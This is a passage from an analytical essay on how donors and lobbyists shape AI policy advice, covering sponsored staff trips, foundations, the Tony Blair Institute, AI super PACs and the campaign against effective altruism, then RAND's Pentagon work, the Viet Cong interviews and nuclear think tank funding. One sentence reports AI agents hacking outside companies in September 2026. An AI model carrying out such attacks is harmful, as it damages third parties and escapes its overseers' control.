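The timing looks bad but proves little, because a 269-page draft could not have been written in four days. The draft also requires large developers to undergo outside safety audits twice a year, whereas the association had lobbied for voluntary standards. The trip could matter more later, when those counsels help decide which provisions survive in committee.

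A second sponsor, the Innovative Future Collective, has taken senior aides to San Francisco, Los Angeles, New York and London, with visits to companies such as Meta, Amazon, Palantir and Anduril. *AI Lobbyists Are Flying Congressional Staffers Around the Country on Luxury Trips* (Moore, 2026) found that 12 of the collective's 15 advisers were current or recent corporate lobbyists. At least six had AI clients, such as OpenAI and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. A fundraising firm for Senate Democrats set up the collective, but some of the group's advisers lobby for companies whose money pays for attack ads against Democrats.

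Aides do learn on these trips how businesses use AI, which a lawyer on a House committee may well never have seen. *Connecting the Dots*, an account by the software industry's research foundation, describes meetings on the subject at Autodesk, Salesforce and SAP. Aides also disclose the travel, so the sponsor is easy to identify. But on a tour that includes no critics, they learn about a company's product and its view of regulation at the same time, with only a few days to distinguish between them.

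### Foundations and present harms

In October 2025 ten foundations, led by the MacArthur Foundation and the Omidyar Network, announced Humanity AI, a promise to spend $500 million over five years. Their concerns include AI's effects on democracy, education, work and culture. These concerns are much closer to what Deborah Raji and Suresh Venkatasubramanian wanted Congress to discuss in 2023 than to catastrophic AI risk.

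The coalition mainly funds organizations outside government. An aide would usually meet its grantees as witnesses or callers, whereas a Horizon fellow works in the same office. Work on present harms may therefore now have more funding but still have less access to government. The coalition's members also fund other pipelines. Packard has given to Horizon, TechCongress and FAI, and the Doris Duke Foundation has given to FAI.

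Some civil-society groups train people for government. Aspen Digital's *Rising Civic AI Leaders* describes a free, three-month online course for AI professionals who are new to the public sector. The participants it names include a state AI director in Maryland and a privacy manager in San Francisco. Participants receive no stipend, which limits the course to people who can spare the time.

### The Tony Blair Institute

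The Tony Blair Institute for Global Change, which the former British prime minister founded in 2016, places advisers alongside ministers and officials in more than 40 countries. Host governments agree to the arrangement, but the institute hires and employs the advisers. Its largest donor is the foundation of Larry Ellison, co-founder of the software company Oracle. Lighthouse Reports and the New Statesman reported in September 2025 that Ellison had given or pledged at least £257 million since 2021 and that the institute had grown to nearly 1,000 staff.

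The institute urges governments to adopt AI quickly, connect their databases and introduce digital identity schemes. Oracle sells databases and cloud computing to governments. In February 2025 Ellison told Blair at a conference in Dubai that countries should gather their data, including health records, into one system that AI could use. Former employees told the reporters that the institute had promoted Oracle, but the institute says its policy work is independent of its donors.

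Blair supported identity schemes long before Ellison funded his institute. His government passed a law for national identity cards in 2006. Britain's current Labour government has announced a digital ID and a national data library, both of which the institute supported, but Labour had promised the library in its 2024 manifesto. Like the company gifts that Bertrand and colleagues studied, Ellison's donations may simply have helped an ally promote its existing views much more widely.

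Ministers in London can also ask universities and a dozen other think tanks. Ministers in a small government with few technical staff may have nobody else to ask, so the institute's advisers could add the most skill there but also narrow the advice ministers hear the most.

### How the money compares

Companies and their executives also spend on elections. Leading the Future is a network of super PACs, which are political committees that can spend unlimited sums on campaigns but can't give to candidates. Its backers include Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The network's leaders described it as a "counterforce" to groups that want to slow AI down, according to Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry’s AI fight*. Early reports named OpenAI itself as a backer, but the newsletter Obsolete quotes the company denying that it gave the network money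 or any other support.

In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports AI safeguards. The gift exposed what Pigman, in *AI's bitter rivalry heads to Washington*, called a bitter rift between Anthropic and a rival company. In July, Public First Action announced a $15 million effort to win over conservatives (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*).

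| Money | Date | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's lobbying, all subjects | 2025 | $26 million |
| Google's lobbying, all subjects | 2025 | $16.5 million |
| Leading the Future | Pledged in 2025 | $100 million |
| Public First Action's conservative campaign | Announced July 2026 | $15 million |
| Humanity AI | Pledged in 2025, over five years | $500 million |
| Ellison's gifts and pledges to the Tony Blair Institute | Since 2021 | At least £257 million |
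| Good Ventures' gifts to Horizon | 2023 | $11.8 million |
| Stipends for one round of FAI's course | 2026 | Up to $30,000 |

Some of these figures are pledges and others are spending, and they cover different periods, so they can't be meaningfully added. The money also pays for different things, including ads that might change who holds a seat and fellows who might change what the holder knows. One of Leading the Future's committees spent $118,350 in a week on ads against Alex Bores, a New York legislator who co-wrote an AI safety bill and was running for Congress. That is slightly less than a mid-level Horizon fellow earns in a year.

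### The campaign against effective altruism

In September 2026 the heads of several AI companies called for slower development after AI agents hacked outside companies. Trump dismissed the fears as a hoax and told Nvidia's chief executive, "The robots will not be taking over." The same week, the Department of War posted its slogan against effective altruism. *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) reports that David Sacks described groups with ties to the movement as a "Doomer Industrial Complex". *Behind the Trump administration’s pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) describes an organized effort to cast the movement as the enemy.

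Some of the hostility was older. Pete Hegseth complained of "sanctimonious rhetoric" in a post attacking Anthropic for refusing the military unrestricted use of its models. The Effective Altruism Forum entry *Department of War* had reproduced it by April.

The administration's main argument is that the movement's safety rules would let China overtake the United States. A second is that the movement's values are alien to most Americans. Curi and Caputo (2026, *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO*) obtained a memo, circulated in the White House in late September, in which a Trump political adviser made this second argument. The adviser accuses effective altruists of putting "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families" and of having "built the AI-doom pipeline", and names Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as a founder of the network. Nolan and Forlini add a motive that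 officials mention less, the fear that slower AI development would hurt the stock market.

Critics also argue that the movement hides its money. Crozier (2026) reported on September 17, in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*, that allies of Anthropic back organizations that warn about AI. Critics often target the Tarbell Center, which pays journalists to work in newsrooms, much as Horizon pays people to work in government. Tarbell told the Washington Examiner, for *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*, that donors have no editorial control and that it does not choose fellows by ideology. NBC did disclose who paid for its Tarbell fellow.

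A report by the Bull Moose Project, a conservative group, put the spending of a donor network around Coefficient Giving at $5.9 billion. Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* calls the New York Post's presentation of the report deceptive. The total is a poor measure of spending on AI policy, because Coefficient Giving also pays for things like malaria prevention. Aiden Buzzetti, the Bull Moose Project's president and a critic of the network, is an alumnus of the conservative course at FAI, a think tank the network has helped fund.

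Conservatives who worry about AI face the same suspicion. In May 2026, Humans First, a campaign aimed at Trump's supporters, organized a letter asking him to have the government examine and approve the most powerful models before release. More than 60 people signed, including Steve Bannon. The Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* reports that some Trump allies suspect the group is a front because effective altruists were involved in its origins. Those origins are fair to report, but Bannon is unlikely to be acting on behalf of effective altruists. Encode AI, which lobbies for state AI laws, has faced similar charges. It says in the Washington Examiner's *Red-state AI regulation push has links to the Left* that it works with both parties.

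Lucas (2026), in *AI Claims Political Neutrality*, criticized Anthropic for taking advice on elections from groups with left-leaning donors, including even a center-right think tank, evidently FAI. Anthropic replied that its partners' funding spans the political spectrum.

People accused of being effective altruists mostly respond by denying it. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, has said she doesn't identify with the term, and her brother Dario says he isn't a member of the movement. These denials don't settle much, because Anthropic's early staff and funders had strong ties to it. A better reply is that worry about AI isn't limited to effective altruists. Nolan and Forlini cite a Politico poll in which 63 percent of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity.

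Hostility also comes from the left, for nearly the opposite reason. Gyauch-Lewis (2026) argues in *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* that Silicon Valley's elite embraced the movement because it justified hoarding wealth.

### Lost posts and lost access

No public report appears to name a fellow, grantee or official who lost a post because of the September campaign. The clearest loss came five months earlier, in April 2026. The Commerce Department had chosen Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to run the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests advanced models. Straight Arrow's *Third AI leader out in a year* reports that the administration pushed Burns out after four days over his ties to Anthropic. In The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026), the department says it changed course while Burns was still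 being onboarded and picked Chris Fall, a science official from Trump's first term.

The two accounts are compatible, since a department can change direction because of someone's former employer. Burns came from companies, though, so his case shows that a link to Anthropic can be a liability but provides little evidence about donor-funded fellows. Fall also left early, after three months, in July. Collins (2026), in *Trump's head of AI safety agency just resigned*, found no public reason for his resignation.

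Amodei had also lost access before September. When Anthropic staff asked about a meeting with Trump, White House officials advised against it. One told Curi and Caputo that Amodei was "a little too weird" for the president.

The campaign's effects on fellows would be hard to see, because an agency that no longer wants Horizon fellows can stop interviewing them. The Horizon Institute for Public Service's *Apply by 6/21 to attend Horizon's AI Innovation & Security Policy Workshop* (2026) lists the White House science office and the testing center among the workplaces of the previous year's attendees, so some people from Horizon's programs had entered the administration by the spring. The number of fellows who start in federal agencies in 2027 will be better evidence of the campaign's effects.

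### Does rivalry cure narrowness?

If each donor favors its own view, many donors should give officials many views, and people in each pipeline have a reason to expose the others' mistakes. This has worked to some extent. Congress heard Matheny and Scharre argue for licensing and FAI argue against it. Conservatives also criticize their own side. Hammond and a colleague called the Republican TRUMP AMERICA AI Act "a Disaster".

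The competing groups overlap in funding, people and assumptions. FAI and CNAS take money from Coefficient Giving and run a network with Horizon. FAI's AI team also mentors in MATS, a program that trains AI safety researchers, and MATS's *FAI AI Team* lists "Conservative / center-right AI talent development and rapid placement" among the team's topics. Ball was a fellow at FAI and at the America First Policy Institute (2025), a think tank close to Trump, before joining OpenAI in 2026, and he keeps a non-resident post at FAI. Most of these groups take for granted that the United States must stay ahead of China, so an official could hear from all of them without hearing a serious argument against racing China.

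These pipelines leave out groups without donors. People wrongly refused a flat or a welfare payment by software, for example, have no fellow in the Senate and nobody to fly aides to meet them. Humanity AI has weakened this objection since 2023, though its foundations still choose which harms to fund. The American Innovation Policy Forum plans listening sessions around the country, which could help if they bring back complaints that the forum's founders didn't expect.

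Officials can also choose advisers who agree with them. Conservative aides take FAI's course, and the new center-left forum is trying to shape the Democratic position. Since House aides almost never move between the parties, a pipeline on the other side may add nothing to what an office hears. The executive branch can also remove advisers. *The U.S. relied on these science advisers* (Riddle, 2026) reports that the Trump administration has dismissed hundreds of volunteer science experts. In November, *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety are reporting* (PBS News, 2026), an Associated Press story, described requests for officials at the AI testing center, formally part of the Commerce Department, to report informally to a White House office. If testers answer to people who want a particular result, a range of outside views won't help much.

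The invented office from the first section shows how these problems combine. There, an independent outsider cut the chance of missing a flaw from 30 percent to 9 percent. Now suppose the outsider and the office's usual adviser share one judgement a fraction r of the time, and that, separately, the office listens only to the adviser it prefers a fraction c of the time. The chance of missing the flaw is

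0.3 − 0.21(1 − r)(1 − c)

If r and c are both one half, the chance is about 25 percent, so three-quarters of the benefit of rivalry is lost. Hiring more advisers from pipelines that resemble each other, or that the office ignores, would recover little of that loss.

Hammond, who works in the think tank world himself, objects to the contest itself. In *Think Tanks Have Defeated Democracy* (Hammond, 2026), he argues that think tanks and nonprofit advocates have replaced parties driven by ordinary citizens, leaving voters without a voice. In many other democracies, parties control their own think tanks, often with public money, as a guest explains in the Niskanen Center's *How think tanks drive polarization and policy*. Voters can punish a party for bad advice, but they can't vote out donors like Dustin Moskovitz or Larry Ellison, even when those donors compete with each other.

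## RAND and the Pentagon: defense analysts from 1948 to Vietnam

Decades before the RAND Corporation took Open Philanthropy's money for AI work, it supplied the Pentagon with civilian analysts. The Air Force paid for most of its research, and a private foundation contributed a small sum at the start. Several RAND analysts took government jobs and changed how the Pentagon chose weapons and, for a few years, how every federal agency was supposed to plan its budget. During the Vietnam War, RAND also interviewed Viet Cong prisoners and defectors, and its researchers drew opposite conclusions from the interviews.

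### Ford's loan and the Air Force's contract

At the end of the Second World War, the Army Air Forces wanted to keep some of the civilian scientists who had helped win it, so they set up Project RAND (short for research and development) inside the Douglas Aircraft Company. According to RAND's *Our History*, the first assignment was to design a "world-circling spaceship" in three weeks.

RAND's arrangement with Douglas was awkward because the company sold aircraft to the officers RAND advised. In February 1948 the Air Force chief of staff approved a split, and RAND incorporated as a nonprofit on May 14, according to INFORMS's *RAND Corporation*. The Ford Foundation gave RAND an interest-free loan and guaranteed a bank loan, which together provided $1 million in operating capital, according to the Philanthropy Roundtable's *Ford Helps Privatize RAND*. Ford enlarged its loan in 1952 so that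 RAND could take on other subjects. H. Rowan Gaither, the lawyer who chaired RAND's board, became Ford's president in 1953.

Ford's money made RAND independent of an aircraft maker, but RAND still had one main customer, which allowed RAND's researchers a good deal of freedom. Gerald Hickey, an anthropologist who studied Vietnam's highland peoples, wrote a report in 1962 that offended powerful people in the Pentagon, yet he worked for RAND in Vietnam longer than any other researcher.

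### Systems analysis and the bomber bases

RAND's best-known method was systems analysis. Systems analysts compare complete ways of doing a job, including the bases, fuel, crews and defenses, and the enemy's likely response, whereas a simpler study might compare one bomber with another. They ask which way achieves the most for a fixed budget, or achieves a fixed result at the lowest cost.

Albert Wohlstetter, a logician by training, applied the method to the question of where the Air Force should base its bombers. In *Campaign Time Pattern, Sortie Rate, and Base Location*, Wohlstetter and Rowen (1952) pointed out that bombers based overseas might fly more than two and a half times as many strikes in a given period as the same force flying from the continental United States, so the Air Force could get the same number of strikes with less than 40 percent of the bombers.

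But a base close to Soviet targets is also close to Soviet bombers. As a simplified illustration, suppose a surprise attack destroys a fraction v of the overseas force on the ground and none of the force at home. Overseas basing then delivers more strikes only if

2.5(1 − v) > 1

which means that v must be below 60 percent. If each overseas bomber also costs half as much again to supply and defend, strikes per dollar fall by a third, and the limit drops to 40 percent. The best place for a bomber therefore depends on something that a comparison of flying distances leaves out.

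Wohlstetter, Hoffman and colleagues (1954) covered many more factors in the full study, *Selection and Use of Strategic Air Bases*. They measured the distances from bases to targets, to gaps in enemy defenses, to sources of supply and to the places from which the enemy could attack. They worked out how these distances jointly affected costs and losses in the air and on the ground. They compared forward overseas bases, overseas bases farther back, and home bases with refueling either in the air or at overseas stops. Home bases with overseas refueling stops did best. The forward bases in the Air Force's existing plan did badly because a surprise attack would probably destroy most of the bombers there.

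The Air Force had sponsored this criticism of its own plan, and it took some of the advice. *The Wizards of Armageddon* (1983), Fred Kaplan's history of the nuclear strategists, describes a long round of briefings before Air Force leaders accepted the main argument in late 1953. They planned to keep more bombers at home in a crisis and use overseas bases mainly for refueling. The change was partial, since the Strategic Air Command, which flew the bombers, went on rotating B-47s through Britain and Morocco for years. Even without the study, new tankers and the long-range B-52 would have reduced the need for overseas bases. Wohlstetter's clearer contribution was to make planners ask how many bombers would survive an attack, as well as how much damage the bombers could do.

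*Overseas Bases in Unlimited War*, an *Air Force Magazine* article now online at Air & Space Forces Magazine, argued that Wohlstetter undervalued the bases. If the United States put missiles on them, an enemy would have to destroy them before starting a war. Wohlstetter replied in RAND's *On the Value of Overseas Bases* that he thought the bases "indispensable" but had examined only their use in supporting the nuclear deterrent, not their political and economic roles. That is a fair defense of the study, but an official who read only its conclusions might overlook how narrow the question was.

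### RAND's people in the Pentagon

Robert McNamara became defense secretary in 1961 and recruited from RAND. Charles Hitch, its chief economist, became the Pentagon's comptroller, and Alain Enthoven, a RAND economist barely thirty, ran the systems analysis staff. Henry Rowen, Wohlstetter's co-author, joined the office that handled international security. The government paid their salaries, unlike those of today's fellows, but all three had learned to analyze problems at RAND.

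The Air Force had mixed feelings about the analysts' rise. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cost/Effectiveness* called RAND "a creature of the Air Force" and described McNamara's use of its people as somewhat ironic. Some observers thought the Air Force was lucky that McNamara had adopted its ideas. But the same methods helped him refuse the B-70 bomber fleet the Air Force wanted.

Glenn Kent, an Air Force general who later worked at RAND, describes a "competition of sorts" between Enthoven's systems analysts and the Pentagon's research and engineering office. In *Thinking About America's Defense*, Kent recalls spending most of a year studying, for the research office, every way to limit the damage from a nuclear attack, from missile defenses to fallout shelters. He concluded that offensive weapons dominated the balance with the Soviet Union. His methods were much like those of the civilian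 analysts, and his work gave the secretary a second source of advice.

### Program budgeting

Hitch's main project was the program budget, which groups spending by purpose and projects it over several years. The old budget listed what each service bought, such as equipment, fuel and labor. The new one puts Air Force bombers, Air Force missiles and Navy missile submarines together under strategic nuclear forces, so the secretary can ask whether another submarine would do more than another squadron of bombers. RAND had produced the first budget of this kind for the Air Force in 1952.

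In August 1965 President Johnson told civilian agencies to adopt the Pentagon's budgeting system. Rowen moved to the Bureau of the Budget around this time and helped spread it. Agencies had to define their goals, compare ways of reaching them and write up the results, but few had enough analysts to do this. Their goals were also harder to define than the Pentagon's. A school lunch program helps farmers, children's health and education, and analysts have no neutral way to decide which purpose it belongs under. Congress kept appropriating money under the old headings. In 1971 the Nixon administration dropped the requirement for civilian agencies, though the Pentagon kept its own version.

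The analysts' influence outlasted program budgeting. The sociologist Elizabeth Popp Berman argues in *Thinking Like an Economist* (2022) that the system left behind offices of policy analysis and encouraged universities to open policy schools, some with Ford Foundation money. The schools' graduates learned to judge a policy by its efficiency, which in her view made it harder for officials to argue from rights or equality. S. M. Amadae argues in *Rationalizing Capitalist Democracy* (2003) that analysts who claimed an objective method took authority away from officers and elected politicians.

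This type of narrowing can occur even when analysts disagree about policy. Two of Enthoven's staff could reach opposite conclusions about a missile and both leave out whatever they couldn't measure.

Enthoven and his colleague K. Wayne Smith defended systems analysis in *How Much Is Enough?* (1971). Before it, they argued, each service made the case for its own weapons, and the secretary had little independent basis for choosing among them. They also argued that an explicit calculation lets opponents see its assumptions and attack them. This argument is weaker when critics lack analysts of their own or cannot see the calculation, and much of RAND's work was secret. The historian Bruce Kuklick doubts that the experts mattered as much as either side supposes. He argues in *Blind Oracles* (2006) that officials mostly used strategists' ideas to justify what they already intended to do.

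### The Viet Cong interviews

RAND's work in Vietnam is a good test of Kuklick's view. In late 1963 Rowen, by then at the Pentagon, set aside money for a study of the Viet Cong, the Communist-led guerrillas in South Vietnam. The Pentagon gave the work to RAND, Rowen's former employer. Until then the South Vietnamese government had refused American researchers access to prisoners, and officials knew little about why the guerrillas fought.

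Two political scientists, Joseph Zasloff and John Donnell, led the first phase with a team of Vietnamese interviewers. *Viet Cong Motivation and Morale in 1964* (Donnell, Pauker and Zasloff, 1965) covers 145 people: 52 southern prisoners, 42 southerners who had gone north for training and come back, 31 defectors, 16 suspects and four northern prisoners. The team began with structured questionnaires but dropped them in November 1964 because the answers didn't lend themselves to useful statistics.

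RAND's analysts found that the Viet Cong were committed. Men over thirty who had fought the French formed the backbone of the movement and saw the war as a continuation of the struggle for independence. Younger recruits had joined for many reasons, including poor schooling, anger at injustice in their villages and a wish to avoid the government's draft. Most defectors had left because they were ill or exhausted or missed their families, and many still admired the cause.

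Zasloff and Donnell briefed General William Westmoreland, the American commander, and the ambassador, Maxwell Taylor, in December 1964. In January they briefed officials in Washington, including the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the State Department. Mai Elliott, an interviewer and translator on the project, reconstructed the reactions decades later in *RAND in Southeast Asia*, drawing on interviews with former staff and RAND's own studies. Several historians discussed the book with her in Martini, Brigham and colleagues' *Roundtable on Mai Elliott. RAND in Southeast Asia* (2010). By her account, Westmoreland asked whether the Viet Cong believed in God, and his senior staff insisted that the findings must be wrong because the Americans were the good guys. In Washington, Rowen told his boss, John McNaughton, that he thought "we're signed up with the wrong side", and McNaughton agreed.

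When nothing changed, some RAND managers concluded that research had to be "actionable" to matter. Guy Pauker, a political scientist at RAND, suggested using the interviews to find out what the Viet Cong feared. Leon Gouré, a specialist on the Soviet Union, took over the project and decided that the Viet Cong feared air power most. RAND's budget for Vietnam research then rose from $100,000 to $1 million, and much of the new money came from the Air Force.

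| | First phase, 1964 | Gouré's phase, 1965 |
|---|---|---|
| Interviews | 145 | About 450 |
| Main question | Why do they fight? | What weakens them? |
| Bombing of villages | Guerrillas claimed it brought them recruits; evidence inconclusive | Villagers mostly blamed the Viet Cong |
| Advice | Treat prisoners better to encourage defection | Use more air surveillance and attacks, improve propaganda |
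| Audience | About 15 briefings in Saigon and Washington | Regular briefings for McNamara, plus Congress and the press |

### How good was the evidence?

Gouré, Russo and Scott wrote in *Some Findings of the Viet Cong Motivation and Morale Study* (1966) that no interviewee had claimed to have joined the Viet Cong because of air or artillery attacks. About 360 of the interviewees were southern guerrillas or their supporters. If these had been a random sample, finding no such case would imply that fewer than about 0.8 percent of the movement had joined because of attacks. But the three acknowledged that their interviews were not a statistical sample, and there were strong reasons to expect bias.

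Most of the people Gouré and his co-authors interviewed were in government custody. Anthony Russo, one of the co-authors, met a prisoner who begged for his life and whose thumbs were swollen because his captors had strung him up by them, according to The Nation's *The Secret Origins of the CIA's Torture Program*. A prisoner treated this way might well say what he thought his captors wanted to hear. Another problem was that the air war in the South grew sharply during 1965, so anyone it drove into the Viet Cong would have had to join, serve and end up in government custody within months to appear in the study. Refugees were a poor guide to villagers' views too, because they had fled to government areas and those who stayed behind might have felt differently.

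Gouré's team put greater use of air power first on its list of recommended actions in the 1966 report, but the report also contained evidence against this advice. Villagers blamed the government or the Americans when an attack hit a village with no guerrillas in it, and a few interviewees knew people whom the attacks had pushed into joining the Viet Cong. Viet Cong forces had grown during the year, which the team attributed to intensive drafting. A cautious reader could have concluded that warnings and careful targeting mattered a great deal.

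The first phase also deserves some skepticism. Robert Brigham, a historian in the roundtable, describes it as finding a strong link between American firepower and support for the Viet Cong, but Donnell and colleagues were more careful in the printed report. They attributed to the guerrillas the claim that when one innocent peasant was killed, ten rose in his place, and wrote that the data "do not permit firm conclusions". Prisoners committed to the Viet Cong also had reasons to say that bombing didn't work.

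### What the dissenters achieved

RAND researchers who had done or read the interviews protested that Gouré was misreading them. RAND brought in Konrad Kellen, a refugee from Europe who had served in Army intelligence, to look at the evidence again, but didn't ask Gouré to resign. In a recording quoted in Gladwell's *Saigon, 1965*, Kellen recalled finding Gouré "extremely partisan" in favor of the South. In September 1966 he wrote to Gouré asking whether anyone could guarantee that villagers bombed by Americans would not join the Viet Cong. RAND later sent a manager, Gus Shubert, to Saigon, where he found a demoralized office and judged Gouré's methods shabby.

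RAND pulled Gouré out of Vietnam in April 1967. He had been involved for more than two years, while the number of American troops there rose from about 23,000 to more than 400,000. Walt Rostow, Johnson's national security adviser, had used his findings in optimistic speeches for the president. Even Westmoreland had thought some of Gouré's optimism excessive. The dissenters corrected RAND's record fairly well, and RAND published several reports that disagreed with Gouré's, but those reports reached the same officials far less regularly.

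Some reports also reached the public much sooner than others. Donnell and colleagues' study circulated inside the government in March 1965, and the Defense Department released it six years later. In April 1970 RAND's Stephen Hosmer predicted a massacre if the Communists won, which supported President Nixon's case against a quick withdrawal. The Pentagon declassified his report a month later and sent it straight to the press. In a 1966 paper, David Mozingo foresaw that North Vietnam could launch an offensive in the South. The paper spent so long in internal review that he suspected RAND of suppressing it. RAND released it after the Tet Offensive of 1968 had proved him right.

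In October 1969 six RAND researchers published a letter calling for complete American withdrawal from Vietnam, and four colleagues published a letter opposing it. Edwin Moise, another historian in the roundtable, notes that the six had done considerably more work on Vietnam than the four. RAND mostly hired people who supported the war, so learning more about it seems to have turned some of them against it. Many colleagues were furious with the six, partly because they feared the letter would endanger RAND's funding from the Air Force. In 1971 Daniel Ellsberg, a RAND analyst, leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret government history of the war, with help from Russo, Gouré's former co-author.

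Elliott thinks that RAND was often willing to give its clients bad news. RAND commissioned her book, and much of the internal correspondence no longer exists, so the record may make managers look better than they deserve. Still, the reports support her view, since RAND employed and published people on both sides. Wohlstetter (1968), in *On Vietnam and Bureaucracy*, was more worried by what critics would make of the war, and warned that the "lessons" of Vietnam might turn out to be the worst of its disasters.

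The first briefings cast doubt on Malcolm Gladwell's argument, in a BBC *Viewpoint*, that heeding Kellen might have changed the course of the war. McNaughton had heard the unwelcome reading in person before Gouré's, but he had already decided that the United States should be willing to "get bloodied" in Vietnam to keep the trust of its allies, even if it failed there. Marilyn Young, a third historian in the roundtable, points out that officials from Kennedy's administration to Nixon's knew most of what the pessimists could have told them, or could easily have found out.

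## Nuclear policy research: a small field with few donors

From the early 1970s, private foundations paid for another group of nuclear experts, most at universities rather than at RAND. They worked mainly on arms control (limiting weapons by agreement), and two of them became secretary of defense. Only a few foundations supported the field. When the MacArthur Foundation, one of the two largest funders, decided to stop funding it, the field stood to lose about a third of its private money.

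### Ford, Carnegie and MacArthur

The Ford Foundation made the first large grants. Its president, McGeorge Bundy, had been national security adviser during the escalation in Vietnam. He and Paul Doty, a Harvard chemist, feared that the arms control experts of the Second World War generation would retire without successors. In March 1973 Ford's board approved $4.5 million for research and teaching. Harvard got $3 million and founded what is now the Belfer Center, and Cornell, Stanford and MIT received smaller grants. Bundy sped up the program by skipping Ford's usual procedures, but this meant that a few people who knew one another chose the universities.

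More than 400 research fellows passed through the Harvard center in its first 25 years. Cornell, which received $400,000, put "peace" in its program's name and became better known for critics of the arms race than for future officials. The same donor could therefore support quite different outlooks, at least when it gave universities multi-year funding.

The Carnegie Corporation of New York, a foundation separate from the Carnegie Endowment think tank, started a program called Avoiding Nuclear War in 1983, when tensions were high and dialogue was scarce (Carnegie Corporation of New York, 2012). MacArthur followed in 1984 and over the next seven years gave $133 million to 655 recipients, including Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers. Carnegie funded policy research, unofficial diplomacy and the training of new experts, but not direct political advocacy, its program officer Carl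 Robichaud told Open Philanthropy (2014).

### The Nunn-Lugar program

The policy gain most often credited to this money is the Nunn-Lugar program, through which the Pentagon paid to secure and destroy weapons in the former Soviet Union. In 1989 MacArthur gave the Brookings Institution $5 million. Brookings, which Carnegie also supported, worked with teams at Harvard and Stanford on ways for the superpowers to reduce nuclear dangers together. At Harvard, Ashton Carter led a study of what might happen to the Soviet arsenal if the country broke up.

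In *Nunn-Lugar Report*, a case study on Open Philanthropy's website, Soskis (2013) reconstructed what happened next. In mid-November 1991 Senator Sam Nunn, a Georgia Democrat, and Representative Les Aspin withdrew a plan to spend defense money on aid to the Soviet Union, because colleagues saw it as foreign aid and the White House gave little support. Six days later David Hamburg, Carnegie's president, brought Carter to brief Nunn and Richard Lugar, an Indiana Republican. Carter stayed to draft a bill with the senators' aides, and two days later he gave the same briefing to 16 senators over breakfast. On November 25 the Senate approved $500 million by 86 votes to 8.

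Carter's study was one of several things that changed between the failed plan and the successful one. Lugar's support made the bill bipartisan, and Soviet officials had come to Washington to ask for help. Nunn had worried about Soviet weapons since a visit to Moscow that August, and his staff and Lugar's were already working on a similar scheme. Soskis thinks Nunn might have passed such a bill without the foundations, but almost certainly later, when the Soviet Union no longer existed. That seems about right, and even a few months' delay could have mattered.

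By December 2009 the program had dismantled or eliminated 7,514 warheads and 768 long-range missiles. Arms treaties would presumably have eliminated some of these anyway. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, had earlier dismissed the program as wasteful.

The grants also worked as a pipeline into government. Carter oversaw the program as an assistant secretary of defense, and he and William Perry, who had led the Stanford team, both later headed the department, as the Commonwealth Club notes. Jane Wales, whom the U.S. Department of Defense lists among the program's early contributors, had funded Carter's work while she was employed at Carnegie, and then joined the National Security Council staff.

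### Money from weapons makers and governments

Foundations compete with donors that have a direct stake in nuclear weapons. In *No such thing as a free donation?*, Egeland and Pelopidas (2022) tried to find out how much money these donors give think tanks and how it affects them. They started with the top 40 foreign policy and top 40 defense think tanks in the University of Pennsylvania's 2017 ranking, 53 in all because some were on both lists. They excluded seven that published too little about their donors, and Transparency International because its subject was too narrow. The remaining 45 were mostly American and European, with a few from China, India, Japan, Russia and South Korea.

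The study covered donations from two kinds of "nuclear vested interests": companies that make or maintain nuclear weapon systems, and 39 governments whose security strategies rely on nuclear deterrence, including every NATO member as of 2019. It counted money from embassies, armed forces and foreign or defense ministries, but not grants from research councils and aid agencies.

| Think tanks | Took company money | Took government money | Took both |
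|---|---|---|---|
| All 45 | 58% | 91% | 56% |
| Top ten in either category | 80% | 90% | 70% |

Egeland and Pelopidas report that all 45 think tanks took money from one source or the other. But their percentages correspond to 26 that took money from one source, 41 from the other and 25 from both, which leaves three with neither. Those three may be among the nine formally tied to governments that rely on deterrence, such as those of Russia and China. CSIS, the top-ranked defense think tank, disclosed receiving between $1.6 million and $3.6 million from 11 nuclear weapons companies in fiscal 2018. Lockheed Martin gave to 14 of the 45, more than any other company.

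The result depends largely on the definition, which counts any Danish or Canadian institute with a grant from its own foreign ministry as funded by a nuclear vested interest. The company figures are more informative, because a missile maker has a narrower reason to give than a foreign ministry does.

### What the interviewees said

In 2020 and 2021, Egeland and Pelopidas also interviewed 13 people. Nine were current or former analysts, fellows or directors at think tanks in the sample. The other four had managed grants, two for governments that rely on deterrence, one for a nuclear weapons contractor and one for a foundation.

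Outright censorship was rare, but the analysts gave examples. One resigned after a director canceled a research project, reportedly under pressure from its main funder. Another had worked at a think tank that closed when a government withdrew its money. The analyst believed the government did this because the staff had questioned nuclear deterrence.

Self-censorship was much more common. All but one or two of the nine analysts admitted to it, and all nine considered it a problem for the field. When asked whether they had avoided a topic because donors or managers would dislike it, one answered "all the time". Another, who studied disarmament in a nuclear-armed state, avoided the most controversial topics. The grant managers described the same pressure. A former foreign ministry official said the government's main deterrent was "the ability to deny opportunities for funding in the future".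 The contractor's manager hoped that grantees would hesitate to contradict the company's interests.

Egeland and Pelopidas consider a third effect, which they call filtering, the most important. Donors rarely need to change analysts' conclusions because they choose which analysts to fund. An analyst who defends deterrence may sincerely believe in it and still have the job because a donor wanted that view. Bertrand and colleagues offered a similar explanation for why nonprofits echo the companies that fund them.

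The interviews are good evidence that these things happen, partly because the analysts were admitting to something that reflects badly on them, but they don't show how often. The two researchers, who describe their sample as unrepresentative, chose some interviewees deliberately and found others through earlier interviewees' suggestions, so people with grievances may be overrepresented. They also didn't compare the publications of think tanks that took more of this money with those that took less, and they had no real control group because nearly every institution in the sample took some. Donor lists often omitted amounts and did not show whether a gift reached the people who write about nuclear weapons. Funders with an interest in the results also don't always get the answer they want. The Air Force, for example, sponsored the RAND study that criticized its own bomber bases.

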